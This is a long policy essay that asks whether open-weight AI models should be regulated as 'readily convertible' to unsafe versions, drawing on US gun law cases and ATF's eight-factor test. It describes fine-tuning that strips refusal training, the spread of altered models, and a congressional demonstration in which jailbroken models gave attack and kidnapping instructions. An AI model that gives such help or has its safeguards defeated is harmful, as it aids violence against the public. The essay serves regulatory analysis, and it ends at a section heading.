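# Should regulation treat open AI models as readily convertible to unsafe versions?

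## What is the question, and why does gun law bear on it?

Under the "readily convertible" standard in United States firearms law, an object that cannot fire a shot still counts as a firearm if a person could make it fire without much time, skill or equipment. Companies that sell such objects therefore have the same duties as gun sellers.

Some AI models raise a similar problem. Their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, then publish them in a form that anyone can alter to stop the refusals. A regulator may therefore find that a model is safe as published but unsafe once altered. The question is which result should decide how the law treats the model.

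### Open-weight models and their safeguards

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. The model learns them in training, and they determine what it does with any input. Some developers, including Anthropic, keep the weights private and let people use the model only through an app or a paid connection. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have released such models, and so have Meta and OpenAI in the United States. People often call them "open source", though the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review on which more than 30 countries and international bodies advised, notes that most of these releases leave out the training code and the data. The weights alone are still enough to run and alter a model.

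Openness has real benefits. Researchers who can't afford to train a large model can study one. Small firms can adapt one to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and people with sensitive data can keep it on their own machines. Most of these benefits depend on the user's freedom to run and change the weights without permission, and the risk depends on the same freedom.

A safeguard is anything a developer builds into a model or its training to stop it from giving dangerous help. The familiar kind is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves its knowledge in place. Pretraining data filtering comes earlier and keeps dangerous material out of the data the model first learns from, so the model has less dangerous knowledge to withhold.

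The difference shows when someone tampers with the weights. Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on a smaller set of data, is a normal way to adapt a model to a new job, but it can also undo refusal training. Using it to add knowledge the model never learned is harder. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experimental study of filtering, found that filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to tampering as models with the best safeguards added after training. However, a filtered model can still work with dangerous information if a user supplies it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

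A company that runs its own model can screen requests, watch for abuse, close accounts, and send a fix to every user at once. It loses all of these controls when it publishes the weights, and nobody can recall the copies. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where developers post models for download, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but it does not stop anyone who has already saved the file or posted it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it or see what people are doing with the old one. The only remaining protection is whatever is built into the weights themselves, which users can change.

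### What makes an object a firearm

A law on dangerous objects can cover an object for what it does, for what its maker designed it to do, or for what someone can readily make it do. The Gun Control Act (GCA), the 1968 federal law on gun sales, uses all three. The definition in the U.S. Code's *§ 921. Definitions* covers any weapon that "will", "is designed to", or "may readily be converted to" fire, meaning "expel a projectile by the action of an explosive". A working hunting rifle is covered because it will fire, and one with a broken firing pin is still covered because its maker designed it to fire. The conversion clause adds weapons that will not fire and were not designed to, but can readily be made to.

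Congress's definition of a firearm gives one example, "including a starter gun", the pistol an official fires to start a race. A starter gun fires blanks, and its maker deliberately blocks the barrel, so as a rule it will not shoot a bullet and isn't designed to. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a case about kits for building guns at home, the Supreme Court majority reasoned that the definition can include starter guns only because they can be readily converted. A person with no special knowledge can turn one into a working firearm with everyday tools in less than an hour.

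A model whose only safeguard is refusal training resembles a starter gun, which contains the mechanism behind an obstacle that someone can remove. A model with well-filtered training data is more like a replica with parts of the mechanism missing. The replica's owner has to obtain or make those parts, which is a different and usually bigger job.

The comparison is imperfect because the Supreme Court read the definition as two requirements, and the three criteria are only one of them. The object must also be a "weapon", meaning an instrument of combat. Some industrial tools that use an explosive charge to drive a projectile fall outside the GCA for this reason. Hardly anyone would call a general-purpose chatbot a weapon, so a rule for models could not reuse that word and rely on "readily" for the rest. It would have to specify which dangerous thing it covers.

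### What follows from classification

Congress passed the GCA shortly after the assassinations of Robert Kennedy and Martin Luther King, having found that criminals could too easily get untraceable guns, often by mail order. Businesses that make, import or deal in firearms must hold a federal license, keep sales records, and run background checks on private buyers to keep guns from criminals. Makers and importers must also mark each gun with a serial number, which police can use with the sales records to trace a gun after a crime. The GCA treats the frame or receiver, the main body of a gun, as a firearm by itself, so a company cannot avoid these duties by selling that part separately.

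These duties fall on businesses. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains, a private person who makes a gun for personal use does not have to put a serial number on it. The conversion wording matters because the government has little hope of supervising what people finish in their garages, but it can find the company that sold them the nearly finished gun. Model developers are in much the same position as that company. There are few of them, and they are easier to identify than the many people who might remove a model's safeguards.

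The National Firearms Act (NFA) is older, narrower and stricter. Congress passed it in 1934 to restrict weapons it saw as particularly dangerous. OPB's *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026) recounts that it did so through registration and a $200 tax. The NFA covers machine guns, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, silencers, and "destructive devices" such as grenades. Its definition of a machine gun has the same three-part structure as the GCA's. The U.S. Code's *Machine Guns, Destructive Devices, and Certain Other Firearms* (2023) includes any weapon that "shoots, is designed to shoot, or can be readily restored to shoot" more than one shot automatically at a single pull of the trigger. A central registry records who holds each weapon, and a private person needs the government's approval before making or transferring one.

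Part of the NFA is now in doubt. In 2025 Congress cut the tax to zero for silencers and short-barreled guns, and on August 5, 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that Congress's power to tax no longer supports the registration duties for the untaxed weapons. The ruling does not affect the machine gun definition, because machine guns and destructive devices still carry the $200 tax, as the lawyer Halbrook notes in *$0 Tax Left NFA with No Constitutional Basis* (2026).

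The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) classifies guns under both the Gun Control Act (GCA) and the National Firearms Act (NFA). Since 2022, its rules have listed eight factors for judging what is "readily" done, including time, expertise and equipment. The two laws use nearly the same phrase, but it leads to a background check under the GCA and to advance permission under the NFA. Regulators of AI would likewise have to decide separately whether a model is readily convertible and what its developer must do if it is.

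### Why the question is live

On April 22, 2026, members of the US House of Representatives typed requests into AI models that had no safeguards. The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha with funding from the Department of Homeland Security, ran the closed-door session with the House Homeland Security Committee. NCITE (2026) reported two days later that members and students asked about attacks, explosives and other violence, and that the models gave detailed answers without refusing.

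*House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico report reprinted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, also describes a comparison from NCITE's research. Users asked two models to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The model with its safeguards intact refused, and the altered one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer "in under three seconds". Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access".

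The session showed clearly that altered models answer dangerous questions, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers would help anyone. Neither NCITE nor Politico reports that an expert checked the answers or compared them with search engine results, and someone who gets a quick answer about nuclear bombs is still far from being able to build one. The organizers also hid the models' names, so outsiders cannot tie the results to specific releases.

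Congress has nonetheless remained interested. NCITE returned on September 1 for an all-day event, this time with demonstrations for all of Congress (NCITE, 2026). In July, the House Committee on Homeland Security announced that its chairman was continuing a joint investigation into the security risks of Chinese open-weight models.

The supply of altered models has grown quickly. NCITE puts the number made by the most popular method at zero in 2023 and more than 5,000 by September 2026. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, found over 6,000 of the same kind on Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024. The two totals differ, and neither measures how many people use the models or for what, but both counts rose sharply. Altering a model also takes less skill than it did. The head of Alice, a company that tests models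 for AI developers, told NPR that work that used to need a senior data scientist now runs on a $400 laptop. The models people alter are also fairly capable. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

Some people remove safeguards for legitimate purposes, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks, according to Michigan Public. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that models are tools, like search engines, and objected to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable for everyone else. Policymakers still disagree about whether open-weight models should face stricter or looser rules than closed ones.

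### The proposal

The question is whether the law should treat a released model as its unsafe version when the effort needed to defeat its safeguards falls below a set level. Effort here means the time, money, skill, equipment and data a person needs. Suppose a hobbyist can strip a released model's refusal training in an afternoon. The regulator would ignore that training and assess what the model can do without it. If the safeguards held out against serious effort, the developer would get credit for them. This would give developers a reason to build safeguards that are hard to remove, which testing the model only as published does not.

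Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, come close to this proposal. They argue that developers should assess an open-weight model by what others can extract from the weights rather than by how it behaves on release. But they assume an actor with resources comparable to those of the developer's own team, and few of today's safeguards would do much to stop such an actor. The proposal here is narrower because it disregards only the safeguards that are easy to remove.

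To work as law it needs four things.

1. A defined end state. For a gun this is a bullet leaving the barrel, which anyone can check. Models have no such event. A model that refuses nothing is not dangerous if it knows nothing of use, so the end state has to include a hazardous capability, meaning an ability that would give real help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon.

2. A measure of cost. Minutes, tools and skill carry over from guns, while data and computing power are new. Copying is the awkward part. Every starter gun needs its own conversion, but one capable team can strip a model and post the result, after which everybody else pays only for a download. The rule has to say whose cost it counts.

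3. A threshold. The GCA contains no number of minutes or dollars. It has the starter gun, and the Supreme Court used that as its yardstick. A rule for models would need a figure, or a reference case of its own.

4. A consequence. This could be as light as keeping records or as heavy as a ban on release without permission. A gun dealer meets each buyer and can run a check each time, whereas a developer publishes weights once and has no say over the copies that follow. Duties that apply before release, such as testing or approval, therefore transfer to models more easily than duties that apply at every sale.

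## How did courts decide when a gun was "readily" convertible?

Neither the GCA nor the NFA defines "readily", so for half a century federal judges worked out its meaning case by case. They sat in district courts, which hold trials, and in the regional appeals courts above them, called circuits. One circuit's reading does not bind another. Some cases were prosecutions for having a gun illegally. Others were forfeitures, in which the government goes to court to keep an object it has seized and the owner tries to get it back.

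Judges borrowed freely from decisions under either law, whether the wording was "converted" (GCA) or "restored" (NFA).

### Starter guns

The easiest cases concerned starter guns, which the GCA mentions by name. In 1969 Goodwin Lee, who ran a mail-order business on Long Island and had no firearms license, imported thousands of them from Molso, an Italian manufacturer. Federal agents seized 16,179. One agent took four at random, converted them in four to twelve minutes, and fired live ammunition from each. Another expert converted others in three to eight minutes. None of the eighteen samples took longer than twelve minutes, and Lee offered no evidence to the contrary. In *United States v. 16,179 Molso Italian .22 Caliber Winlee Derringer* (1971), the Second Circuit held that guns that can be made dangerous so quickly are readily convertible, "whatever else that term may mean". The court did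 not set an upper limit on conversion time because the case did not require one.

Lee had shown the agency handmade samples beforehand, and it had agreed that they were not firearms. But a metallurgical engineer testified that the factory guns contained poorer metal, which made them easier to convert. Molso had warned Lee in a letter that one model was not difficult to convert. Lee withheld the letter from the agency and ordered more than 20,000 of that model and none of a more expensive one that resisted conversion. He argued that the government had to prove guilty knowledge. The judges disagreed, reasoning that a person who imports such things for a living is "bound to know or to inquire" whether they can be converted.

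The other starter gun belonged to Ben Mullins, who had a felony record. Police found him with it in a Missouri church in 2002. A jury convicted him of possessing a firearm as a felon, and he appealed, arguing that a starter gun was not a firearm. ATF's expert, Richard Vasquez, had looked over the gun but had not converted it. He estimated that someone with no specialized knowledge would need "easily less than an hour" to do so, and that he could do it himself in minutes if nothing went wrong. The Eighth Circuit found this sufficient to uphold the conviction in *United States v. Mullins* (2006), and the Supreme Court drew on the same estimate in 2025.

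The defense expert had suggested that the conversion was too dangerous to count as ready. The prosecutor answered that a felon on his way to a robbery would not be deterred by the danger, and the judges thought this a fair argument. They added that the government had to show only that somebody could readily convert the gun, not that Mullins meant to.

### Guns that took hours

The harder cases involved machine guns. Larry Smith kept and eventually sold a Thompson submachine gun that could not fire because someone had welded the barrel shut. A previous owner had registered it as unserviceable. The only witness on how hard it would be to repair, an ATF officer, said the most practical method would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. The trial judge convicted Smith without deciding whether that counted as "readily", so the appeals judges sent the case back for an answer.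 The trial judge replied that it was "a matter of judgment" and that, given the purpose of the law, a working day was quick enough.

In *United States v. Smith* (1973), the Eighth Circuit accepted in a few lines that a gun needing eight hours to convert was readily convertible. The judges asked only whether substantial evidence supported the finding, and one witness's testimony was enough. They did not explain why eight hours was quick enough or whether sixteen would be. Later courts nevertheless used eight hours as the outer benchmark.

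Scroggie appeared again in *United States v. Catanzaro* (1973), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut about a sawed-off shotgun with broken and missing parts. The shotgun's manufacturer had gone out of business. Scroggie identified the parts from a reference book, and a colleague learned that Smith & Wesson had bought the old stock and got the parts for under $15. Scroggie then got the shotgun working in about an hour.

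That hour doesn't include the time needed to find the parts. A defense witness with long experience in gun manufacturing had asked several gunsmiths for them and failed to get any, which suggests that an ordinary owner might have failed too. The judge sided with the government, partly because a Smith & Wesson manager testified that the company's salesmen told gun dealers about the parts. The judge also rejected the argument that a gun is "restored" only when it returns to factory condition, ruling that it only has to fire.

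The fullest discussion is in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. One TRW, Model M14, 7.62 Caliber Rifle* (2006). William Alverson, an expert gunsmith, had bought a rifle built from cut-up pieces of the M14, a military rifle capable of automatic fire. The rebuilt rifle was semiautomatic, firing one shot for each pull of the trigger. ATF seized it in 2002 as an unregistered machine gun. Vasquez, the expert in the Mullins case, estimated that converting it to automatic fire would take about 45 minutes. Alverson's own expert estimated four to six hours to factory standard, or two to three with handmade parts that might malfunction. The trial judge had ruled for the government without a trial, so the appeals judges had to read the evidence in Alverson's favor. They assumed the conversion would take six hours and still ruled against him, two to one.

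Judge Karen Nelson Moore, for the majority, began with the dictionary. "Readily" is a relative word, she reasoned, and describes a process that is reasonably fast and easy, though not necessarily the fastest or easiest. From the earlier cases she then collected eight things that judges had considered:

- the time the work takes
- how difficult it is
- the expertise it calls for
- the equipment it calls for
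- whether any missing parts are easy to get
- the expense
- how much of the weapon has to change
- whether the work would damage the weapon or make it malfunction

Moore added that whether an object counts as readily restored depends on how complex it is. A car that took ten hours and $500 to restore would probably count, but a skateboard that took the same time and money would not.

The comparison fits the ordinary meaning of "readily," but it is an odd test for a law about danger, because six hours of work is the same obstacle to a criminal whether the gun is complicated or simple. Applied to AI, it would heavily favor the regulator, because training a large model costs so much that almost any later effort to remove its safeguards would seem small by comparison.

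Judge Richard Griffin dissented, arguing that it defied common sense to call more than four to six hours of an expert gunsmith's work quick and easy. He quoted legislative history from 1968 under which "readily restored" meant "only a simple mechanical operation". He noted that the seller had assured Alverson in writing that no one could convert the rifle without ruining its main part. Griffin considered *Smith* an anomaly. In the other government wins he cited, the work took two minutes, or an hour and $15 of parts, or little more than connecting two pieces.

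The majority replied that those judges had found particular guns readily convertible without setting an outer time limit. That is correct, since a ruling on a two-minute conversion doesn't settle whether a six-hour one qualifies. But the six-hour result therefore rests mainly on *Smith*, a short opinion about one officer's estimate. The precedent's reach then grew in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Dodson* (2013), where a gun that took 90 minutes to restore with widely available parts seemed easy to restore compared with the six-hour and eight-hour examples.

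### The museum pieces

The government's most instructive defeat was *United States v. Seven Misc. Firearms* (1980), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. ATF had seized seven items from the National Rifle Association's museum in Washington. The government said four were machine guns, one was a short-barreled rifle, and two were pistols built to fire small rockets. None worked. Most had come to the museum with blocked barrels and missing parts, several after the manufacturer or the Army had disabled them.

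At trial, ATF's expert, Edward Owen, took an early Colt rifle from the museum's collection and fitted it with parts from a working Colt that ATF owned. This took him about three minutes, and he testified that the rifle would then fire automatically. Judge Oliver Gasch was not persuaded, because the museum's rifle was a rare prototype and an ordinary person was unlikely to have the parts. He added that anyone who did own a complete working rifle would hardly take it apart to repair one that didn't work.

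The other guns would take much longer. An experimental Army rifle called the T-44-E4 would take a master gunsmith more than four hours in a workshop with $65,000 of equipment, assuming no surprises. Trying to save the original barrel might destroy it, and a badly fitted replacement could make the gun blow up in the shooter's hands. A second Army rifle, the T-48, would need at least 30 hours. Making new parts would take 12 hours for one rocket pistol and nearly 14 for the other, and no witness knew where to buy ammunition for them. Gasch ordered the government to return all seven items.

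| Court and year | Object | Time in evidence | Skill, tools and parts | Readily convertible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit, 1971 | Imported starter guns | 3 to 12 minutes | Federal agents and experts | Yes |
| Eighth Circuit, 2006 | Starter gun | Under an hour | No special knowledge | Yes |
| U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, 1973 | Broken shotgun | About an hour, plus the search for parts | ATF officer, parts under $15 | Yes |
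| Sixth Circuit, 2006 | Rifle rebuilt from M14 pieces | Up to 6 hours | Gunsmith with machinery | Yes |
| Eighth Circuit, 1973 | Welded submachine gun | About 8 hours | Equipped machine shop | Yes |
| U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1980 | T-44-E4 rifle | More than 4 hours | Master gunsmith, $65,000 workshop, no proven source of parts | No |
| U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1980 | Rocket pistols | 12 to 14 hours | The same workshop, no ammunition | No |
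| U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1980 | T-48 rifle | At least 30 hours | The same workshop, scarce parts | No |

### What mattered besides time

Conversion time alone does not explain the rulings in the table. The T-44-E4 might have taken less time to convert than the Thompson, but of the two, only the Thompson counted as a machine gun. Equipment does not explain the rulings either, because the Thompson and the M14 also required a proper workshop.

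The availability of missing parts comes closest to explaining the decisions. Every gun that the courts found readily convertible either had what it needed or lacked something that a person could buy. The shotgun in *Catanzaro* is the clearest example, and the Sixth Circuit had already reached the same result in a 1993 case about a disassembled gun whose missing part was on open sale. But Gasch found no adequate source of parts for the museum guns. The Sixth Circuit distinguished Alverson's rifle from those guns because it had all the necessary parts and took less time to convert. For AI models, the counterpart of a scarce part is knowledge that developers kept out by filtering the training data.

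The risk of damaging the gun mattered too, though less consistently. One method of repair might have broken the barrel of Smith's Thompson, but Scroggie described another that avoided the problem. Gasch saw no good way to avoid that risk with the museum rifles. Courts differed on risk to the person. Gasch treated the chance that a rifle would explode as a point against the government, whereas the judges in *Mullins* assumed that a robber would accept the danger.

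Courts reached opposite conclusions about whether a launcher without available ammunition counted as a weapon, though the cases involved somewhat different wording. *Catanzaro* cites a 1972 appeals decision that a Japanese mortar was a firearm even though there was no evidence that anyone had made shells for it since 1945. Eight years later, the lack of ammunition helped persuade a court that the rocket pistols did not count as weapons.

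The results also depended partly on the burden of proof. Gasch held that judges must read forfeiture laws strictly and that the government must clearly prove every element. The Sixth Circuit applied customs rules under which the government needed only probable cause, after which Alverson had to prove that his rifle was not a machine gun. A month later, the Ninth Circuit found that analysis persuasive in a parallel case about the same kind of rifle (opinion reproduced in FindLaw, 2006). Because "readily" has no exact limit, the burden matters a great deal in doubtful cases, where the owner got the gun back under Gasch's approach but the government kept it under the later one.

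The setting probably mattered too, though it has no bearing on how long a repair takes. Smith kept his gun under a shed and sold it for cash, while the museum displayed its guns to visitors. Gasch remarked that he knew of no other case in which the government had seized items from a recognized museum.

### Whose skill, and whose workshop?

The conversion times in the table are for different people. Federal agents converted Lee's starter guns. The eight-hour figure in *Smith* is for work in a machine shop, but the court did not specify who would do it. Alverson's expert estimated his own time with the right machines. *Mullins* is the only one of these cases in which a witness gave times for both an amateur and an expert, and the gun was readily convertible under either figure.

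A Florida trial judge tried to define "readily" in a 1999 case, *United States v. Aguilar-Espinosa*. His test assumed a "reasonably skilled and informed but not necessarily expert" worker with commonly available tools, and it expressly excluded the resources of a master machinist. Griffin relied on this definition in his dissent. The majority gave no definition of its own and dismissed this one as one judge's impression, which he had never applied to the gun in his case. It added that Alverson's rifle might meet the test anyway.

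In 1982, the Ninth Circuit had instead considered the defendant's own experience of converting guns. The Sixth Circuit noted that this would only have hurt Alverson's case, since he was a gunsmith. But this test cannot work for a law that also binds sellers, because whether a rifle counted as a machine gun would depend on its owner's skill, which the manufacturer cannot know.

Owen had testified that he could make a T-48 fire automatically in less than four hours. Gasch answered in a footnote that the conversion would really take much longer, because nobody who stole the rifle from the museum would be as knowledgeable as Owen and know just where to find the parts. The judges in *Mullins* pictured a criminal who was willing to take risks, which made it easier to call the conversion ready. A regulator who asks what a plausible wrongdoer could do therefore has to decide how clever, patient and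 reckless to assume that person is.

The Supreme Court was eventually asked to take up the dispute. One question in the Justice Department's brief in *Kelly v. United States* is whether a trial judge could rely on what someone "with relevant technical expertise" could do.

There is a good case against judging a gun's convertibility by how easily an expert could convert it, because an expert's six hours of work produce only one machine gun, and the next owner has to find an expert too. With AI models, everyone can use one expert's altered copy, so the effort an expert needs matters most, provided that someone with the skill is willing to do the work and share it.

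### Guns designed to convert

The NFA also covers a weapon that is "designed to shoot" automatically, and for a time this let ATF avoid the argument about how many hours a conversion took. In 1982 ATF ruled that the KG-9, a semiautomatic pistol, was a machine gun because a simple change to one existing part would make it fire automatically, whether or not any KG-9 had done so. ATF found that a combination of features not normally found in sporting guns made this possible.

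The ruling divides the statutory definition into three categories. A gun "shoots" automatically if it does so now. It is "readily restorable" if it once shot automatically but no longer does. It is "designed" to shoot automatically if it never has, but its features make automatic fire easy to achieve through a simple change to an existing part or its removal. Within about a year, ATF applied the same wording to several other guns, including a carbine modeled on the British Sten.

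This shifts the examiner's attention from a repair job, as in *Smith*, to the product itself, which a manufacturer can check before selling any. The modification still has to be "simple", but nobody needs to settle whether six hours is too long. ATF also limited the ruling to pistols made on or after January 19, 1982, so two identical KG-9s made a day apart could have different legal status. That is a sensible way to treat people who bought in good faith, but it is awkward if the concern is what the pistol can do.

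Judges did not fully adopt the three-way division. The Sixth Circuit held that a person can "restore" a gun to automatic fire even if it never fired that way before, which puts guns like the KG-9 back under "readily restored". The court found ATF's explanation of that phrase of little help and declined to decide whether Alverson's rifle was "designed" to fire automatically.

In *S.W. Daniel, Inc. v. United States* (1987), a manufacturer sought a refund of the $400 in tax it had paid on each of 168 guns. The trial judge had given the jury a definition that nearly matched ATF's "designed" wording. The Eleventh Circuit approved that definition, but on the basis that the NFA also covers any set of parts from which someone can assemble a machine gun, if one person holds them all. The court reasoned that a gun already contains such a set if converting it takes only the removal or simple modification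 of a part. The jurors had added that conversion would happen only "in extreme cases and by skilled individuals", but the court held that this was irrelevant under the part of the definition it relied on.

The Ninth Circuit later read "designed to shoot" more narrowly in *United States v. Thomas Kuzma* (2020). Kuzma managed a gun-parts business in Tucson, where ATF found the receiver of an Uzi-type gun without several of the parts it needed to fire. The court held that the phrase refers to a gun's objective structure, not its maker's intent, and that the structure must be one that would fire automatically "in the absence of any minor defect". The KG-9 probably would not meet this test, because the part that stopped it from firing automatically was not a defect.

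A manufacturer can also sometimes redesign a gun so that it no longer legally counts as a machine gun. Gasch treated the museum pieces as redesigned because their makers or the Army had turned them into displays. In 1994 the District of Columbia Circuit rejected ATF's position that a gun that had once been a machine gun always remained one. The manufacturer in that case had removed the features that made the gun automatic.

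### A standard or a list?

A legal standard should let people predict how a court will rule. Suppose a company planned in 2021 to sell a semiautomatic rifle that a competent gunsmith could make automatic in five hours, using parts that are on sale but take a few weeks to arrive. *Smith* and the M14 case suggest that the rifle is a machine gun, while Griffin's dissent and the Florida definition suggest that it isn't. The museum case could support either side, depending on whether a judge paid more attention to the gunsmith or to the parts. The company could use the Sixth Circuit's eight elements to decide what evidence to collect, but the court gave them no weights and set no minimum score.

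Outcomes were easy to predict at the extremes. A gun counted as readily convertible if the conversion took ten minutes with everything at hand, but not if it took 30 hours and depended on scarce parts. Outcomes were uncertain when conversion took between about an hour and more than a working day, and the only decision at the top of that range came in a case where a trial judge had called the question a matter of judgment. The courts did agree that the government need not prove that the owner intended to convert the gun.

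## What is the federal eight-factor test, and what did the Supreme Court say about it?

In 2022 ATF turned the judges' reasoning into a regulation. It was responding to a new product, the weapon parts kit, which a buyer finishes and assembles into a gun at home. When Congress passed the GCA, few people could make a reliable gun themselves because the equipment and materials cost too much. As the Supreme Court later recounted, 3D printing and stronger plastics changed that, and companies began to sell kits. Some companies said a kit was not a firearm, so they sold kits without a license, serial numbers, sales records or background checks.

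Hobbyists enjoyed building the guns, but criminals wanted them too. Law enforcement agencies asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF found the buyer in only about 445 of roughly 45,240 attempts to trace suspected homemade guns.

ATF's *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2022) describes a second problem for the agency. Its old definition of a frame or receiver required one part to house the hammer, the bolt and the firing mechanism, but most modern guns divide these among several parts or have no hammer. Some courts had read the definition strictly, and ATF feared that as many as 90 percent of the guns in the country would have no regulated frame. Its proposal for a new rule drew 290,031 public comments. The Attorney General signed the final version on April 11, 2022, with an effective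 date of August 24.

### The definition and the eight factors

The rule extends "firearm" to a parts kit that a buyer can readily finish into a working gun, and "frame or receiver" to an unfinished one that a buyer can readily make functional. ATF therefore defined "readily". The definition, as printed in the Office of the Federal Register's *Title 27 Alcohol, Tobacco Products and Firearms* (2023), covers a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", even if a quicker or easier one exists. The wording closely follows Judge Moore's in the M14 case, and ATF's eight factors match her list item for item.

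| Factor | What ATF considers | Gun example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the work takes | A first-time user built a pistol from one kit in 21 minutes |
| Ease | How difficult the work is | The last work on one plastic pistol frame is simple enough for a novice |
| Expertise | What knowledge and skill it requires | A starter gun needs no special knowledge, but one museum rifle needed a master gunsmith |
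| Equipment | What tools it requires | Common hand tools are enough for some frames, while the museum rifle needed a $65,000 workshop |
| Parts availability | Whether the gun needs more parts, and how easily a person can get them | An ordinary person was unlikely to have the parts for the museum's Colt prototype |
| Expense | How much it costs | The missing parts for a broken shotgun cost under $15 |
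| Scope | How much of the object has to change | A gun that lacks one screw needs very little change, and a flat sheet of metal needs a great deal |
| Feasibility | Whether the work would damage the object or make it malfunction | Repairing the museum rifle might have destroyed its barrel |

ATF's list is open-ended and, like Moore's, has no weights or minimum score. Suppose a kit takes ten minutes to finish, but only on a machine that costs $5,000. The short time is a reason to call the kit readily convertible, the equipment is a reason not to, and the definition has no rule for deciding which matters more.

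The rule partly settles whose skill counts. The expertise factor concerns the knowledge that a job requires, so a kit's legal status does not change when a gunsmith buys it. One of the rule's examples involves "a person with online instructions and common hand tools", which suggests an amateur with an internet connection rather than an expert like Alverson. But the time factor is how long the work takes, which would differ between an expert and a beginner.

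### Jigs, tools and instructions

Many kits include a jig, a guide that helps the buyer work on a part in the right places. Before 2022, ATF judged an unfinished frame by the frame alone. The 2022 rule lets the agency's director also consider any jigs, templates, tools, instructions or marketing materials that the seller provides.

The regulation illustrates this with five examples. An unfinished frame counts as a frame if it comes with a matching jig or already has guide holes in the right places. A complete frame that someone has cut up but not properly destroyed also counts. A blank for an AR-15 rifle does not count if nobody has started work on its critical interior areas and the seller supplies no tools or instructions. Neither does a flat, unmarked piece of metal for an AK-type rifle if the seller supplies nothing with it.

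The same piece of metal can therefore be a firearm when sold with a jig and unregulated when sold without one. That makes sense if the law depends on how much work the buyer has left, because a jig saves a good deal of it, but it makes less sense as a reading of the word "frame", which names a part.

It also lets sellers get around the rule by leaving somebody else to sell the jig. Seven months after the rule took effect, ATF issued an advisory about possible willful efforts to evade it. Rydberg (2023), in *ATF Issues Advisory on Frame/Receiver Final Rule, Warns Against Willful Violations*, reported that some suppliers of unfinished frames appeared to be structuring transactions or coordinating with others. The problem would be worse for open-weight models, because the people who publish tools for removing refusal training generally have no connection with the model's developer. A rule that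 considered only what the developer supplied would miss most of the help available.

### Raw metal, and the missing number

The rule exempts a casting, forging or similar blank, such as a plain block of metal, until it is "clearly identifiable as an unfinished component part of a weapon". Without the exemption, ATF would have to ask how readily a machinist could turn the block into a gun, and the metal's supplier might need a firearms license. In its reply to critics in the Federal Register (2022), ATF stressed that gun manufacturers could keep buying blanks from unlicensed suppliers, because those suppliers do not provide jigs or similar help. ATF therefore has to decide whether an object is recognizably a gun part before it applies the eight factors.

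The rule sets no threshold in minutes or dollars. ATF came closest to explaining why when it answered commenters who called "readily" vague. It quoted an old Supreme Court decision to say that nobody can expect "mathematical certainty" from language. It added that judges had applied the word consistently for decades, and that anyone who found the statute unclear was objecting to the statute, not the rule. A company unsure about a product could submit it to ATF for classification.

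A more practical argument for leaving the number out is that if the limit were 60 minutes, somebody would design a kit that took 65. The drawback is that companies depend on ATF's classifications, and the 2022 rule showed that ATF can withdraw them. The rule canceled all of ATF's earlier decisions that a particular unfinished frame or parts kit was not a regulated frame, so sellers who had obtained those decisions could no longer rely on them. ATF let its existing classifications of complete frames stand.

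### The challenge in court

Gun makers and home gunsmiths sued before the rule took effect. They brought a facial challenge, a claim that a rule is invalid in general and not only as applied to one product. They argued that the GCA never covers parts kits or unfinished frames, however close to completion. A federal judge in Texas agreed and threw out the rule in 2023, and the Fifth Circuit largely upheld that decision. On March 26, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*.

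Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, focused on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit. The challengers claimed that the GCA covered no kits, so they were wrong if it covered this one. The kit contains every part needed for a semiautomatic pistol. In ATF's test, a person who had never seen the kit built the pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from public YouTube videos.

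### Is a box of parts a weapon?

The GCA covers a readily convertible object only if it is already a "weapon", which excludes toy guns and industrial tools. The dispute was over whether the box of parts was a weapon, since everyone agreed that the finished pistol was.

Gorsuch's main argument was linguistic. "Weapon" is an artifact noun, a word for a thing that people make, typically defined by its intended function. People often use such words before the thing is finished. A novelist may ask a friend's opinion of her new novel when the manuscript is incomplete, and someone may say he bought a table at IKEA when he still has hours of assembly ahead. Similarly, a rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. Gorsuch thought the purpose of the Polymer80 kit was just as clear, not least from its name.

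He also found support in the statute. Congress counted a starter gun as a weapon even before anyone converted it, and covered weapons that are merely designed to fire or that someone can readily convert to fire. It would hardly have done so if "weapon" meant only a working gun.

The challengers' best reply was that Congress says so explicitly when it wants to regulate sets of parts. Its definition of a destructive device includes any "combination of parts" from which a person can readily assemble one, while the clause on ordinary firearms has no such phrase. Gorsuch accepted that this makes the firearms clause narrower, and ATF conceded that it could not use the clause to regulate separate triggers or barrels. But the clause can still cover a kit that contains all the parts needed to build a gun.

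### The starter gun as yardstick

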